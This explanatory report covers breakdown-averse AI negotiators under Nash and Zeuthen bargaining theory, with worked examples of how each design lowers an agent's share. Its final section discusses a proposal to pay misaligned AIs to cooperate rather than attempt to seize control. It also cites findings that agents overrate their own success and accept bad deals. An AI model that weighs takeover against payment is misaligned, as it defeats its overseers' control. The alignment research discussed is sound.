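# Making AI negotiators averse to breakdown, and what it costs them in bargaining

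## Why does an agent that fears breakdown usually get less?

An AI negotiator is a software agent that bargains for a person or organisation, its principal, over matters such as a price, a delivery date or the terms of a legal settlement. The other party, its counterpart, may be a human or another such agent. Breakdown occurs when the parties stop negotiating without reaching a deal. Each then receives either its disagreement payoff, which is what it gets without a deal, or something worse.

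A lost sale may do little harm, a strike does more, and a failed negotiation between armed states can lead to losses greater than the value of everything in dispute. A designer therefore has a reason to build an agent that tries hard to avoid breakdown. Breakdown aversion is any designed disposition that makes an agent give up more to avoid breakdown than a risk-neutral agent with the same stakes would. A risk-neutral agent values a gamble at its average payoff. Designers can produce breakdown aversion by giving the agent diminishing returns in its goals, adding a penalty for disagreement, or setting a fixed limit on the breakdown risk it accepts. Saying that such an agent "fears" breakdown describes how it chooses, and the agent need not feel anything.

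Economists worked out how fear of breakdown affects a bargainer long before anyone thought of building it into software. Their main result is that the party more anxious to avoid breakdown usually settles for less.

### The bargaining problem and Nash's solution

The standard theory goes back to *The Bargaining Problem*, in which the mathematician John Nash (1950) considered two people who can both gain by cooperating but must agree on which of several ways to do so. He idealised them as highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's tastes. A bargaining problem in his sense consists of the outcomes the two could agree on and the outcome that follows if they do not agree.

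Nash measured how much each party values an outcome with a number called utility, which reflects the party's choices among gambles. The utility of a gamble is the average of its prizes' utilities, weighted by the probability of each prize, and a party that always picks the option with the highest average maximises expected utility. Like the Celsius scale, the utility scale has an arbitrary zero and unit, so Nash could set the utility of no cooperation at zero for both sides.

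The shape of a party's utility scale reflects its attitude to risk. Suppose B values every dollar equally. B is then risk-neutral and has no preference between a sure $50 and a coin toss that pays $100 or nothing. A values money by its square root, so a sure $25 has a utility of 5. The coin toss gives A an even chance of 10 or 0, which also averages 5, so A would give up the toss for any sure amount over $25. A's utility is concave, meaning that each further dollar adds less than the one before, and this makes A risk-averse.

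Nash set out conditions that any sensible prediction of the deal two such parties will reach should meet. The parties should not settle on a deal if another would leave both better off. In a perfectly symmetrical situation, they should gain equally. Removing options they would not have chosen should not change their choice. And because the units of utility are arbitrary, rescaling one party's utilities should not change the deal. The only rule that meets all these conditions is that the parties choose the deal that maximises the product of their utility gains over disagreement. Economists call that deal the Nash solution.

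The proof starts with the deal that has the largest product of utilities and rescales both utilities so that this deal gives each side exactly 1. No available deal can now give the two sides a total above 2, because a lottery between such a deal and the (1, 1) deal could then achieve a product greater than 1. All the available deals therefore fit inside a symmetrical square that has one side along the line where the utilities sum to 2. If every point in that square were available, symmetry and mutual advantage would make (1, 1) the answer. The real set of deals leaves out only points that the parties would not have chosen, so (1, 1) remains the answer.

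In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter small possessions. In the solution, Jack ends up with a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and Bill with a pen, a toy and a knife. On the utilities Nash assigned to these objects, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. If they bargain with money instead and both value it dollar for dollar, each makes the same profit. That even split is the benchmark for measuring how much an agent loses by being cautious.

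### Acceptable risk

The product rule selects a deal without describing the bargaining, and on its face it gives little idea why a cautious party should get less. An older account of concession is more helpful. The economist Frederik Zeuthen proposed in 1930 that a bargainer facing an unsatisfactory offer considers how much risk of breakdown it would tolerate before accepting.

Holding out leads either to victory, because the other side gives in, or to breakdown. If the probability of breakdown is r, holding out has an expected utility of (1 − r) times the utility of winning plus r times the utility of breakdown. Conceding brings the utility of conceding for certain. The two are equal when

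r = (utility of winning − utility of conceding) / (utility of winning − utility of breakdown).

This r is the party's acceptable risk, the highest probability of breakdown at which it would still rather hold out than concede. The numerator is how much more the party values getting its own terms than conceding, and the denominator is how much more it values getting its own terms than breakdown.

In Zeuthen's procedure, the side with the lower acceptable risk makes the next concession, and this repeats until the two sides' demands meet. Harsanyi (1956), in *Approaches to the Bargaining Problem Before and After the Theory of Games*, showed that this process leads to the Nash solution. If breakdown has a utility of zero, each side's acceptable risk is 1 minus the ratio of its utility under the other's proposal to its utility under its own. Comparing the two ratios and cross-multiplying shows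 that the side with the lower acceptable risk is the one whose own proposal has the smaller product of utilities. To make the other side concede next, it must make a proposal with a larger product than its rival's, so the bargaining moves towards the largest product available, which defines the Nash solution.

Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) describe a one-shot version in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*. Both sides announce a demand, and if the demands clash, each decides once whether to hold out or concede. When Zeuthen's principle determines who concedes, the equilibrium opening demands are already those of the Nash solution.

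In a hypothetical example, A and B are negotiating how to split $100, and both get nothing if the talks break down. A's utility is the square root of the dollars it gets, while B's equals the dollars it gets. Each demands $60 and so offers the other $40.

A's acceptable risk = (√60 − √40) / √60 ≈ (7.75 − 6.32) / 7.75 ≈ 18%

B's acceptable risk = (60 − 40) / 60 ≈ 33%

A and B have the same sums of money at stake, but B will tolerate almost twice the risk of breakdown. A concedes because $40 already gives it most of the value of $60, and falling from $40 to nothing would be a large loss.

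From these demands, A would concede all the way down to the $40 B offers, because A's acceptable risk stays below B's at every step. B asked for too little, so the table shows the same pair with B opening at $80 instead. The size of each concession is arbitrary, as long as it is large enough that the other side must concede next.

| A demands | B demands | A's acceptable risk | B's acceptable risk | Next to concede |
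|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | $80 | 42.3% | 50.0% | A |
| $45 | $80 | 33.3% | 31.3% | B |
| $45 | $75 | 25.5% | 26.7% | A |
| $40 | $75 | 20.9% | 20.0% | B |
| $40 | $70 | 13.4% | 14.3% | A |
| $36 | $70 | 8.7% | 8.6% | B |

As the concessions get smaller, the demands converge on about $33 for A and $67 for B. The product rule gives the same figure directly. If A receives x dollars, the product of the gains is √x × (100 − x), which peaks where 100 − x = 2x, so x = 33.33. If A were risk-neutral, the two would split the money evenly. A's caution therefore costs it $16.67, a third of its even share, which goes to B.

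At an even split, B would accept about a 2 percent risk of breakdown to get $51 instead of $50, while A would accept only about 1 percent. B can therefore push for more, and A can't risk resisting. They would accept the same risk for another dollar, roughly 1.5 percent, only once A's share has fallen to a third of the money.

### How general the result is

Richard Kihlstrom, Alvin Roth and David Schmeidler proved this pattern as a theorem in 1981. Under Nash's solution, a bargainer does better against a more risk-averse opponent. *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002) states the result for two opponents who have the same preferences and differ only in that the more risk-averse one has a more concave utility function. For instance, if A valued money by its fourth root instead of its square root, its share of the $100 would fall from $33 to $20.

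Kıbrıs notes that the result also holds for the best-known alternative to Nash's rule, the solution of Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for. Kıbrıs also notes that other researchers have extended the result to larger groups and to models that specify the moves of the negotiation.

The result that fear of breakdown lowers an agent's share depends on the possible agreements being riskless, meaning that a deal settles for certain what each side receives. Roth and Rothblum (1982) found in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* that when a deal is itself a gamble that could leave a party worse off than no deal, caution can earn that party better terms.

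The condition makes the theorem slightly odd, because attitudes to risk affect the split even though A's $33 and B's $67 are both certain. Volij and Winter (2002) raise this point in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, where they count the theorem among the most quoted in the field. Roth's answer was that the risk is strategic, because neither party knows what the other will do and each has to allow for some chance that the talks will fail. Volij and Winter object that Nash's model includes no such chance, which makes its influence on the outcome doubtful.

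The objection is fair as a point about interpretation, but the mathematics supports Roth's instinct that breakdown is what matters. *Nash bargaining and risk aversion* (Rausser and Simon, 2016) shows which kinds of risk aversion weaken a bargainer. A bargainer will get a worse deal than some benchmark bargainer would if it is more averse to gambles over outcomes no better than the benchmark's deal, a range with breakdown at the bottom. Extra aversion only to gambles among good deals does not determine which bargainer is tougher. So a designer cannot prevent the loss by confining an agent's caution to bad outcomes, because caution over those outcomes is what reduces the agent's share.

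### Offers under a risk of breakdown

A model can also include the missing probability explicitly. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) studies parties who take turns making offers. In one of its two models, the parties do not mind waiting, but after every refusal there is a small chance that an outside event ends the talks for good.

Suppose that chance is 10 percent and the sum is again $100. If B refuses A's offer, B has a 90 percent chance of making the next one. B is risk-neutral, so A must offer B at least 90 percent of what B would get as the proposer. A has the same 90 percent chance of making the next offer after refusing one from B. But because the square root of 0.81 is 0.9, A finds 81 percent of a sum for certain just as good as a 90 percent chance of the whole sum. B can therefore offer A only 81 percent of what A would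 get as the proposer. The same risk leads A to accept a discount of 19 percent, while B accepts only 10 percent.

If A keeps x when it proposes, B's indifference between accepting and rejecting requires 100 − x = 0.9 × (100 − 0.81x), which gives x = $36.90. When B proposes, A gets 81 percent of that, or $29.89. With a 1 percent chance of breakdown, A gets $33.67 when it proposes and $33.00 when B does. As the chance shrinks towards zero, both amounts approach A's Nash share of $33.33, and the advantage of going first disappears. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky established this convergence in general.

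In this model the party that receives the first offer accepts it, so breakdown never happens. Two risk-neutral parties would also have agreed at once. A therefore gives up a third of its money without making breakdown any less likely.

### Brinkmanship and the designer's problem

Parties can also create the danger of breakdown themselves, most obviously by threatening to walk out, but such threats are often not credible. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein share the economist Thomas Schelling's doubts about whether bargainers can bind themselves to a final offer, since the other side can dismiss the threat unless carrying it out would benefit the party that made it.

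Brinkmanship avoids the difficulty because nobody has to choose disaster. A party bargains by letting a shared risk of disaster grow until someone backs down, as two governments do when they move their forces closer together during a border dispute. The side that will accept less risk gives way first, because the rising risk reaches its limit before the other side's. When A and B each demand $60, A's limit is 18 percent, so B only has to hold out until the risk reaches that level. If B misjudges A's limit, or disaster happens before the risk reaches 18 percent, both lose everything.

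This contest is closely related to the war of attrition, where each party stands firm or concedes and delay reduces what there is to share. Osborne's *The role of risk aversion in a simple bargaining model* analyses a version in which neither party knows how risk-averse the other is. The more risk-averse bargainers concede earlier there too, although they do so because the prize is shrinking rather than because they might face a sudden catastrophe.

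Real negotiations do fail, and a principal may care more about that than about the last few dollars. In *Back to Bargaining Basics*, Rasmusen (2020) offers a simple model of failure in which each side chooses how tough to be. Being tougher gets a side a larger share of the gains from agreement but raises the chance that both sides get nothing. In Rasmusen's simplest example, two risk-neutral sides split the gains evenly when they agree, but they fail to agree half the time. Rasmusen also finds that a more risk-averse side gets a smaller share.

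To illustrate, we can rework his example by giving A the square-root scale and leaving B risk-neutral. A becomes less tough. The chance of breakdown and A's share of any deal both happen to fall from 50 to about 41 percent. With $100 at stake, A's average payoff falls from $25 to about $24, while B's rises from $25 to about $34. A's caution adds about $9 to their combined average payoff, but A's principal gets none of it.

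Whether a smaller share is worth accepting for fewer breakdowns depends on what harm a breakdown causes beyond the lost money. A principal that would also face a lawsuit, a strike or a war might gladly accept these terms. It could still resent them, since the counterpart gains the difference and gives up nothing in return. The designer has to find out how much of the principal's share is lost under each method of building in the aversion, and whether breakdowns can be reduced with a smaller loss.

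## How can breakdown aversion be built in, and what does each way cost?

The three designs lower an agent's acceptable risk in different ways. This risk is the agent's gain from winning instead of conceding, divided by the gap between winning and breakdown. Concave utility shrinks the numerator because the extra money adds little utility. A disagreement penalty, an extra loss the agent counts only if talks break down, enlarges the denominator. A breakdown cap leaves the fraction unchanged but limits the acceptable risk to a fixed maximum, however much the agent stands to gain.

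In the dispute where each side demands $60 of the $100, square-root utility lowered the acceptable risk of breakdown from 33 to 18 percent. A $20 disagreement penalty would lower it to 25 percent, and a cap would hold it to 5 percent. An agent with any of these changes gives way earlier than a risk-neutral one, but the three end up with very different shares and do badly in different kinds of dispute.

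The bargaining losses below come from worked examples, not published results. In each example, the counterpart is risk-neutral and knows how the agent works. The gains from agreement total 1, and a risk-neutral agent would get half.

### Concave utility

The simplest concave utility gives the agent x^a for a bargaining share of x, where a lies between 0 and 1. The Nash solution then maximises x^a × (1 − x), which gives the agent a share of a/(1 + a). That share is a third when a = 1/2 (square-root utility), 47 percent when a = 0.9, and 9 percent when a = 0.1.

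Rausser and Simon give a general condition for one bargainer to be tougher than another. At the deal the other would reach, a 1 percent rise in share must raise the tougher bargainer's utility by a larger percentage than it raises the other's. The same mathematics gives the split against a risk-neutral counterpart. If a 1 percent rise in the agent's share raises its utility by half a percent, the agent gets half as much as the counterpart, which means one third of the total.

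A designer also has to decide what x measures, such as the proceeds of the deal or the principal's total wealth. On a $100 pie, applying the square root to the proceeds costs the principal $16.67 compared with an even split. If it applies to total wealth instead, and the principal already has $10,000, the agent settles for $49.97, only three cents less than an even split, because the curve is almost straight over so small a range.

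Constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) removes this dependence, because an agent's attitude to a given gamble does not change with its wealth. The utility function is u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw), where w is money and a higher α means stronger aversion. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), which proposes making AI systems cautious about their own resources, uses α = 0.01 per dollar as its running example. A gamble's certainty equivalent is the sure sum that an agent values as highly as the gamble. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, give it as −(1/α) times the natural logarithm of the average of e^(−αX), where X is what the gamble pays. With α = 0.01, a coin toss that pays $100 or nothing has a certainty equivalent of about $38, compared with an average payoff of $50.

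On a $100 pie an agent with this utility gets $44, which is a modest price. Suppose instead that it bargains for itself over $10,000. The Nash solution maximises

(1 − e^(−0.01x)) × (10,000 − x),

and the maximum comes where e^(0.01x) + 0.01x = 101. The agent settles for about $457, less than 5 percent of the pie. At that point it already has 99 percent of the most utility that any amount of money could give it. It would accept only a 1 percent risk of losing its $457 for the chance to win the whole $10,000, so the counterpart has little to fear from its refusals.

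The agent's share keeps shrinking as the pie grows. Each tenfold increase in a large pie adds only about $230 to its settlement, so it gets roughly $920 of a $1 million pie. A lower α only shifts the problem to larger pies, because the share depends only on α multiplied by the size of the pie. Forethought also considers an α of 0.000001, which makes an agent nearly risk-neutral about gambles of around $1,000. That agent would get $4,994 of the $10,000, but on a pie of $100 million it would again settle for less than 5 percent.

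But a higher α can make an AI too risk-averse to cooperate. Forethought warns that such an AI would choose a near-certain $10 from stealing over a 51 percent chance of $394 from cooperating. In bargaining, an agent with α = 0.1 would settle for $69 of the $10,000.

These figures apply to an agent bargaining over its own money. A principal can weaken the effect by changing what the agent receives. Forethought compares this to a hedge fund, which uses salaries and bonuses to make traders who are cautious with their own wealth act almost risk-neutrally with the fund's. Suppose the agent with α = 0.01 bargains over $10,000 for a principal and cares only about its 1 percent commission. Its own stake is then at most $100, and it settles for $4,429 of the $10,000 instead of $457. A designer who trains an agent to be cautious about resources therefore needs to know whether it treats the principal's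 money as its own.

### A penalty for disagreement

A disagreement penalty does not touch the agent's attitude to different deals. Every extra dollar counts in full, but breakdown has a value of −K instead of zero. The agent's gain over breakdown is then x + K, and the Nash solution maximises

(x + K)(1 − x),

which gives the agent (1 − K)/2. With K = 0.2, it gets 0.4 of the pie, and with K = 0.5 it gets 0.25. Half of any penalty goes to the counterpart as a larger share. A penalty as large as the pie leaves the agent with nothing.

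A still larger penalty can make the agent accept a deal that is worse for its principal than breakdown. If K is 1.5, the formula gives the agent a share of −0.25, so it would give up the whole pie plus a further quarter of the pie's value, because even that ranks above breakdown on its scale. The designer therefore needs to add a floor, a rule that the agent must refuse any deal that leaves the principal worse off than breakdown really would. Standard models often have a floor built in. *Monotonic Concession Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation* (Endriss, 2006) excludes any deal with negative utility for either side from the start, with breakdown set at zero. That does not help if the penalty has already changed the scale, so the designer must state the floor in terms of the principal's real outcomes.

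AI negotiators can need a floor on the deals they accept even without such a penalty. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), 159 of 162 simulated contract negotiations between customers and suppliers ended in agreement, and the language models accepted deals that made them worse off 15.1 percent of the time. Adding a penalty on breakdown would push them further toward accepting such deals.

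A penalty for breakdown makes an agent breakdown-averse only if it exceeds the loss that breakdown would actually cause. Suppose a failed wage negotiation would bring a strike in which the employer would lose 0.2 of the pie and the union nothing. An agent that counts this loss in its goals gets 0.4, but so would a risk-neutral employer bargaining in person, if the union knew about the loss. This isn't breakdown aversion, because the lower share comes from the employer's weak position, which the agent represents accurately. If the designer adds a further penalty of 0.2, the design reduces the employer's share by another tenth of the pie, to 0.3.

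A breakdown loss for the counterpart raises the agent's share. If the counterpart loses M in a breakdown and the agent's side loses K, the agent gets (1 + M − K)/2, so a strike that hurts both sides equally leaves the split even.

An agent may be given a penalty that its principal does not feel because breakdown would hurt others, such as customers stranded by a strike, or because the agent's developer fears liability. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, distinguish between proxy agents, which represent their users and copy their attitudes to risk, and off-the-shelf tools, whose attitudes to risk are set or tightly limited by their developers. A penalty that matches the principal's true loss suits a proxy agent. An added penalty makes the agent more like a tool, and the principal gets worse terms for the sake of caution that may mainly protect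 others. If the principal is supposed to set the attitude, a questionnaire may give the wrong K, because Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that people's hypothetical choices do not predict their actual ones.

Engineers who control vehicles and supply chains face the same difficulty. Wang and Gros (2022), in *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming*, observe that it is hard to decide how large a penalty on failure should be. A high penalty can make a controller too conservative, and a low one can leave the risk high. They note that engineers therefore commonly limit the probability of failure directly.

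### A cap on breakdown risk

A breakdown cap is such a limit. How much an agent loses by having one depends on how the bargaining proceeds, so Zeuthen's procedure is more useful here than the product rule. In Endriss's version, both agents make proposals at the same time in each round. Each then either keeps its proposal or makes one that is better for the other side. If neither concedes, the talks end in conflict.

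Suppose the agent is risk-neutral except for a cap of c, and the counterpart opens by demanding d. This leaves the agent an offer of 1 − d. When the agent demands x, the counterpart's acceptable risk is

(d − (1 − x)) / d.

As long as this is above c, the agent has to concede, because the cap holds its own acceptable risk at c. The counterpart's figure drops to c when the agent's demand reaches

x = (1 − d) + cd.

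Just below that demand, the counterpart has the lower acceptable risk, so it makes the remaining concessions. With d = 0.9 and c = 0.05, the agent ends up with about 0.145 of the pie. Without the cap, the agent would still have accepted a 31 percent risk of breakdown at that point.

The agent receives what the counterpart first offers plus a fraction c of what the counterpart first demands, so a higher first demand leaves the agent with less. An agent with a 5 percent cap gets 0.43 if the counterpart first demands 0.6, but only 0.05 if it first demands everything. Between two risk-neutral parties without a cap, any opening demand of half or more leads to the same even split.

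A cap of zero would be even worse. Almost every refusal carries some chance of breakdown, so the agent would have to accept the first offer. Moral rules that allow no exceptions have the same problem. *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) argues that if any chance of breaking such a rule makes an act wrong, nearly every act is wrong, while if the rule applies only when a violation is certain, it almost never applies. A threshold in between avoids both results but creates a different problem when there is more than one risk.

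### How the stakes change the price

The size of a dispute affects each design differently. The table shows the agent's bargaining share when the penalty is fixed at $20 and the capped agent's counterpart opens at 90 percent of the pie.

| Size of the pie | Square-root utility | CARA, α = 0.01 per dollar | Penalty of $20 | Cap of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 33.3% | 44.3% | 40.0% | 14.5% |
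| $1,000 | 33.3% | 21.8% | 49.0% | 14.5% |
| $10,000 | 33.3% | 4.6% | 49.9% | 14.5% |
| $100,000 | 33.3% | 0.7% | 50.0% | 14.5% |

A negotiator with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) gives up the largest proportion of the pie in large disputes, while one with a fixed penalty for breakdown gives up the largest proportion in small disputes, where the penalty is large compared with the pie. With square-root utility or the cap, the proportion given up is the same whatever the size of the dispute.

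The flat line for the cap implies, oddly, that the agent acts as though breakdown is worse when the prize is larger. Suppose winning is worth 1 to the agent and conceding is worth 0. An agent without a cap would accept a breakdown risk of at most 1 percent if breakdown were worth −99, because 1/(1 + 99) is 1 percent. A 1 percent cap makes the agent behave as though breakdown were that bad. Because the cap stays at 1 percent whatever the prize, the agent behaves as though breakdown costs $99 in a dispute over $1 and $99 million in a dispute over $1 million.

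A penalty assigns a fixed loss to breakdown, so the risk an agent accepts varies with what it could gain. If breakdown would cost a principal $1 million, a risk-neutral agent that counts the full loss accepts a risk of about 1 percent to win $10,000 instead of nothing. It accepts only 0.01 percent to win $100, and 50 percent to win $1 million. A 1 percent cap on risk is about right for the $10,000, but it allows a hundred times too much risk for the $100 and only a fiftieth of the right amount for the $1 million.

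The cap can still be useful when a designer has no credible estimate of the harm a war would do but is sure that a 10 percent chance of one is too high. The designer then doesn't have to put a number on that harm, although the agent's choices imply one anyway. If the designer does have a reasonable estimate, a penalty uses that information, while a cap ignores it.

### Limits per round and limits in total

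How much a 1 percent cap on breakdown risk protects the principal depends on how often the agent can take that risk. If an agent takes 69 independent risks of 1 percent each, the chance of at least one breakdown is 1 − 0.99^69, just over 50 percent. Risk can therefore build up over a long dispute if the cap applies to each round, or across a principal's many disputes if it applies to each dispute.

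Huemer shows that this is a problem of principle as well as arithmetic. If a rule permits an act only when its chance of causing some grave wrong is below a threshold, two acts can each fall just below the threshold while the chance that at least one of them causes the wrong is well above it. The rule then permits each act but forbids doing both. The same problem arises in negotiation, where a contract with five disputed clauses could count as one negotiation with one cap or as five negotiations with a cap each. The second count lets the agent take almost five times as much total risk.

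The obvious remedy is to cap the total risk. Wang and Gros draw a similar distinction for a vehicle that must avoid obstacles. A stage-wise limit caps the chance of a collision at each moment, while a mission-wide limit caps the chance of any collision on the whole trip. They note that a vehicle can meet the stage-wise limit at every step and the overall risk may still be too high.

The mission-wide limit makes the best plan harder to compute. If the penalty is proportional to the chance of failure, a planner can work backwards from the end, choosing the best action at each step. Wang and Gros show that this standard method does not work for a limit on the whole mission unless the planner carries extra information from step to step. A negotiating agent with a cap on its total risk would also have to track the risk it has already taken and plan for the risk it may still need to take.

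A total cap also weakens the agent's bargaining position. In the alternating-offers model, each refusal carries a 1 percent chance of breakdown. The counterpart makes the first offer, and the agent is risk-neutral apart from a 5 percent cap. If the cap applies to each refusal separately, it never restricts the agent, which gets almost half the pie. But it also doesn't limit how long the agent could keep refusing.

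If the 5 percent applies to all the agent's refusals together, the agent can refuse five times, at a combined risk of 4.9 percent, but not six. A counterpart that knows this can reason backwards from the point where the agent has no refusals left and must accept an offer of nothing. With one refusal left, the agent can refuse and make its own proposal, but the counterpart will then insist on 99 percent, because it has a 99 percent chance of getting everything in the next round. An offer of just under 1 percent is therefore enough to stop the agent from using its last refusal. Working back through all five refusals gives the agent 4.8 percent of the pie.

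That is close to the 5 percent the agent gets under Zeuthen's procedure when the counterpart opens by demanding everything. In both models, a cap that limits the total risk of a dispute leaves the agent with a share about as large as the cap. If a single refusal carried a 10 percent risk, the agent could never refuse.

A principal with several disputes can give up less in bargaining by choosing which ones to risk a breakdown in. The chance that at least one negotiation breaks down is at most the sum of the separate chances, so a total limit holds if the individual limits add up to no more than the total. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) calls dividing up a total limit risk allocation and illustrates it with a racing car. The same risk saves the driver much more time on some stretches of the track than on a straight, so a good strategy takes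 more risk on those stretches and less elsewhere.

Suppose a principal with a total limit of 5 percent has one dispute over $1,000 and another over $100,000, and the counterpart demands everything in both. If the principal caps each dispute at 2.5 percent, it gets $25 from the first and $2,500 from the second. If it gives up the small dispute and allows the full 5 percent in the large one, it gets $5,000, which is nearly twice as much but still a tenth of what a risk-neutral agent would get from the large dispute alone.

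### The estimate behind the limit

An agent can obey a cap on the risk of breakdown only if it can tell how likely breakdown is. Every design that compares risks needs such an estimate, but a cap is meant to guarantee a specific limit, and an agent with a bad estimate can exceed that limit without any visible sign.

AI systems have a poor record of judging their own chances. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked agents to estimate the chance that an agent built on the same model would complete a programming task. They used 100 tasks and three models current at the start of 2026. When reviewing finished work, agents built on Gemini 3 Pro put the chance of success at 77 percent on average, while the true success rate was 22 percent. The figures were 73 and 35 percent for GPT-5.2-Codex, and 61 and 27 percent for Claude Opus 4.5.

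Experience does not reliably correct models' overconfidence. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models remained overconfident as they worked through multi-step tasks and after repeated failures, though some, particularly Claude models, became much less so. Even a modest drop in overconfidence led to far fewer risky decisions, because the models were risk-averse.

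An agent might judge a counterpart in bargaining better than it judges its own code. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of judgment more directly, by having 13 AI agents negotiate prices with a simulated counterpart whose private limits and urgency the researchers knew. The leading models almost always closed a deal when one was possible, but they differed in how accurately they judged the counterpart. An agent that misjudges how urgently the other side needs a deal will also misjudge how likely that side is to walk away.

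Suppose an agent underestimated the risk of breakdown by the same factor as the Gemini agents underestimated failure (23 percent estimated, 78 percent actual). A 5 percent cap on estimated risk would then allow true risks of up to about 17 percent. A designer could compensate by setting a lower cap, which would further reduce the agent's share, or could get the estimate from another source.

The programming study suggests one way to improve it. When Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewing agents to look for bugs instead of checking whether the work was correct, overconfidence fell by up to 15 percentage points, though the agents were still overconfident. Taking the more pessimistic of two estimates also helped for some models. A negotiating system could use a separate agent to look for reasons the counterpart might leave, then apply the cap to the higher of the two risk estimates.

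### When is a smaller share worth it?

The cost in share is only one side of the account, since a principal may also avoid some breakdowns. Zhang and colleagues write a negotiator's average payoff as the probability of a deal multiplied by the average payoff when there is a deal, with no deal counting as zero. If breakdown also does the principal some damage, that has to come off. Let q be the probability of breakdown, s the bargaining share and L the loss from breakdown, measured in pies. The principal's average payoff is

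(1 − q)s − qL.

A tough agent that gets half the pie when it reaches a deal, but fails 10 percent of the time, is worth 0.45 − 0.10L, where L is the damage from a breakdown as a share of the pie. A softer agent that gets 0.4 and fails 2 percent of the time is worth 0.392 − 0.02L. If breakdown does no damage, the tough agent is better by 0.058. The softer agent avoids eight breakdowns in every hundred negotiations, so it is better once L exceeds 0.058/0.08, or about 0.73 of the pie. In a dispute over $10,000, the softer agent is better if a failed negotiation costs more than about $7,250 in legal fees, lost production or other damage.

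The same calculation gives a break-even loss for the other designs. For simplicity, the table uses the same assumed reduction in breakdown risk for each, from 10 to 2 percent.

| Design | Bargaining share | Break-even loss, in pies |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| Square-root utility | 0.33 | 1.54 |
| Cap of 5%, counterpart opens at 0.9 | 0.145 | 3.85 |
| CARA, α = 0.01 per dollar, $10,000 pie | 0.046 | 5.07 |

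Even an agent that gave away the whole pie would be worth using if breakdown meant losing more than 5.6 times the pie's value. For a principal that faces a war, or a lawsuit that could bankrupt it, the share its agent gives up may hardly matter.

The result is much more sensitive to how many breakdowns the agent prevents. If the softer agent with a share of 0.4 reduced the risk only from 10 to 8 percent, L would have to exceed 4.1 pies to justify the smaller share. If it prevented none, as in the basic bargaining models, where the parties always reach a deal, no loss would be large enough.

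The cautious side does better in Rasmusen's model, in which toughness itself causes breakdowns. In the version where one side has square-root utility, and with both sides' behaviour held fixed, that side's caution gains it as much as it loses once a breakdown does it damage worth about 9 percent of the pie. This is partly because the counterpart has a larger share to lose, and so has less incentive to be tough.

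The break-even figure of 0.73 also depends on the tough agent getting half the pie even though breakdown would hurt its principal. That is reasonable if breakdown hurts both sides equally, or if the counterpart does not know about the principal's loss. If only the principal would suffer and the counterpart knows it, any agent that takes the loss into account gets a smaller share. With L at 0.73, even an agent with no added penalty gets only about 0.14. If a deal can only divide the pie, the added penalty of 0.2 is then worthwhile only when L exceeds about 0.85, by which point the softer agent gets nothing.

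## Can an AI model be trained to hold such an attitude?

The worked examples so far assume that a designer can choose an agent's utility function, but developers can't write one directly into a language model. They train the model on examples and feedback, then test what attitude to risk it has learned.

The fullest proposal for training an AI to hold a particular attitude is Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs*, by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill. Its purpose is to enable developers to make deals with misaligned AIs (AIs that pursue goals their developers did not intend), not to improve negotiation.

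### Buying an AI's cooperation

Suppose a misaligned AI thinks it has a 50 percent chance of seizing control of the world. If it is risk-neutral about resources such as money and computing power, its developer would have to offer it more than half of all resources to make cooperating more attractive than trying to seize control. Such an offer would be ruinous, and the AI might not believe it. A sufficiently risk-averse AI would cooperate in exchange for a small payment.

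The running example is again the CARA agent with α = 0.01 per dollar. Its utility never reaches 1, so a 50 percent chance of the whole universe is worth at most 0.5 to it. Suppose it also believes there is only a 51 percent chance that the developer will keep a promise to pay x dollars. Cooperating is better when

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5,

which holds once x is above about $393. The AI therefore prefers a 51 percent chance of $394 to a 50 percent chance of a universe of resources. If it discounts future income at 10 percent a year, a wage of about 10 cents a day is enough.

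This same flat curve led a CARA agent bargaining for itself to settle for $457 of a $10,000 pie. Here the AI is bargaining with its developer, who wants it to bargain softly. The arrangement works only while the AI thinks payment is more likely than a successful rebellion, so it does not protect against an AI that is almost certain of winning.

### Why constant absolute risk aversion?

A CARA agent's attitude to risk does not change with its wealth. This makes CARA a poor model of people, but Thornley and MacAskill consider it a good target for AIs. An AI that saves its wages does not become more willing to gamble on rebellion. Its trainer can also tell which choice fits the target without knowing how much money the AI believes it has, or whether it counts other copies' money as its own. The ceiling on utility also matters, because without one there would always be a prize large enough to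 tempt the AI.

They also expect a sophisticated AI to keep this attitude on reflection. A common argument against risk aversion is that risks average out over many gambles. For example, an agent that values its total winnings by their square root and has no other money would take $40 for certain over a coin toss for $100, because the toss is worth only $25 to it. But if it had to make the same choice for a hundred such offers together, it would choose the tosses, which are worth about $4,990 to it, over the sure payments, which total $4,000.

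The CARA agent values one toss at $38 and a hundred independent tosses at $3,800, so it turns them all down. That stability is useful for safety but a disadvantage in bargaining. When the agent negotiates for itself, it concedes as readily in its thousandth dispute as in its first, even though most of the risk has averaged out by then.

### Training with documents, lotteries and pay

Some of the proposed methods use existing techniques. A developer can write risk aversion into a model's specification, which sets out how the model should behave, and train the model on it. The developer can also train on synthetic documents that describe AIs as risk-averse, since some evidence suggests that models behave the way AIs are described in their training data. It can also reward cautious answers to hypothetical questions, or use activation steering, which adjusts the model's internal activity while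 it runs.

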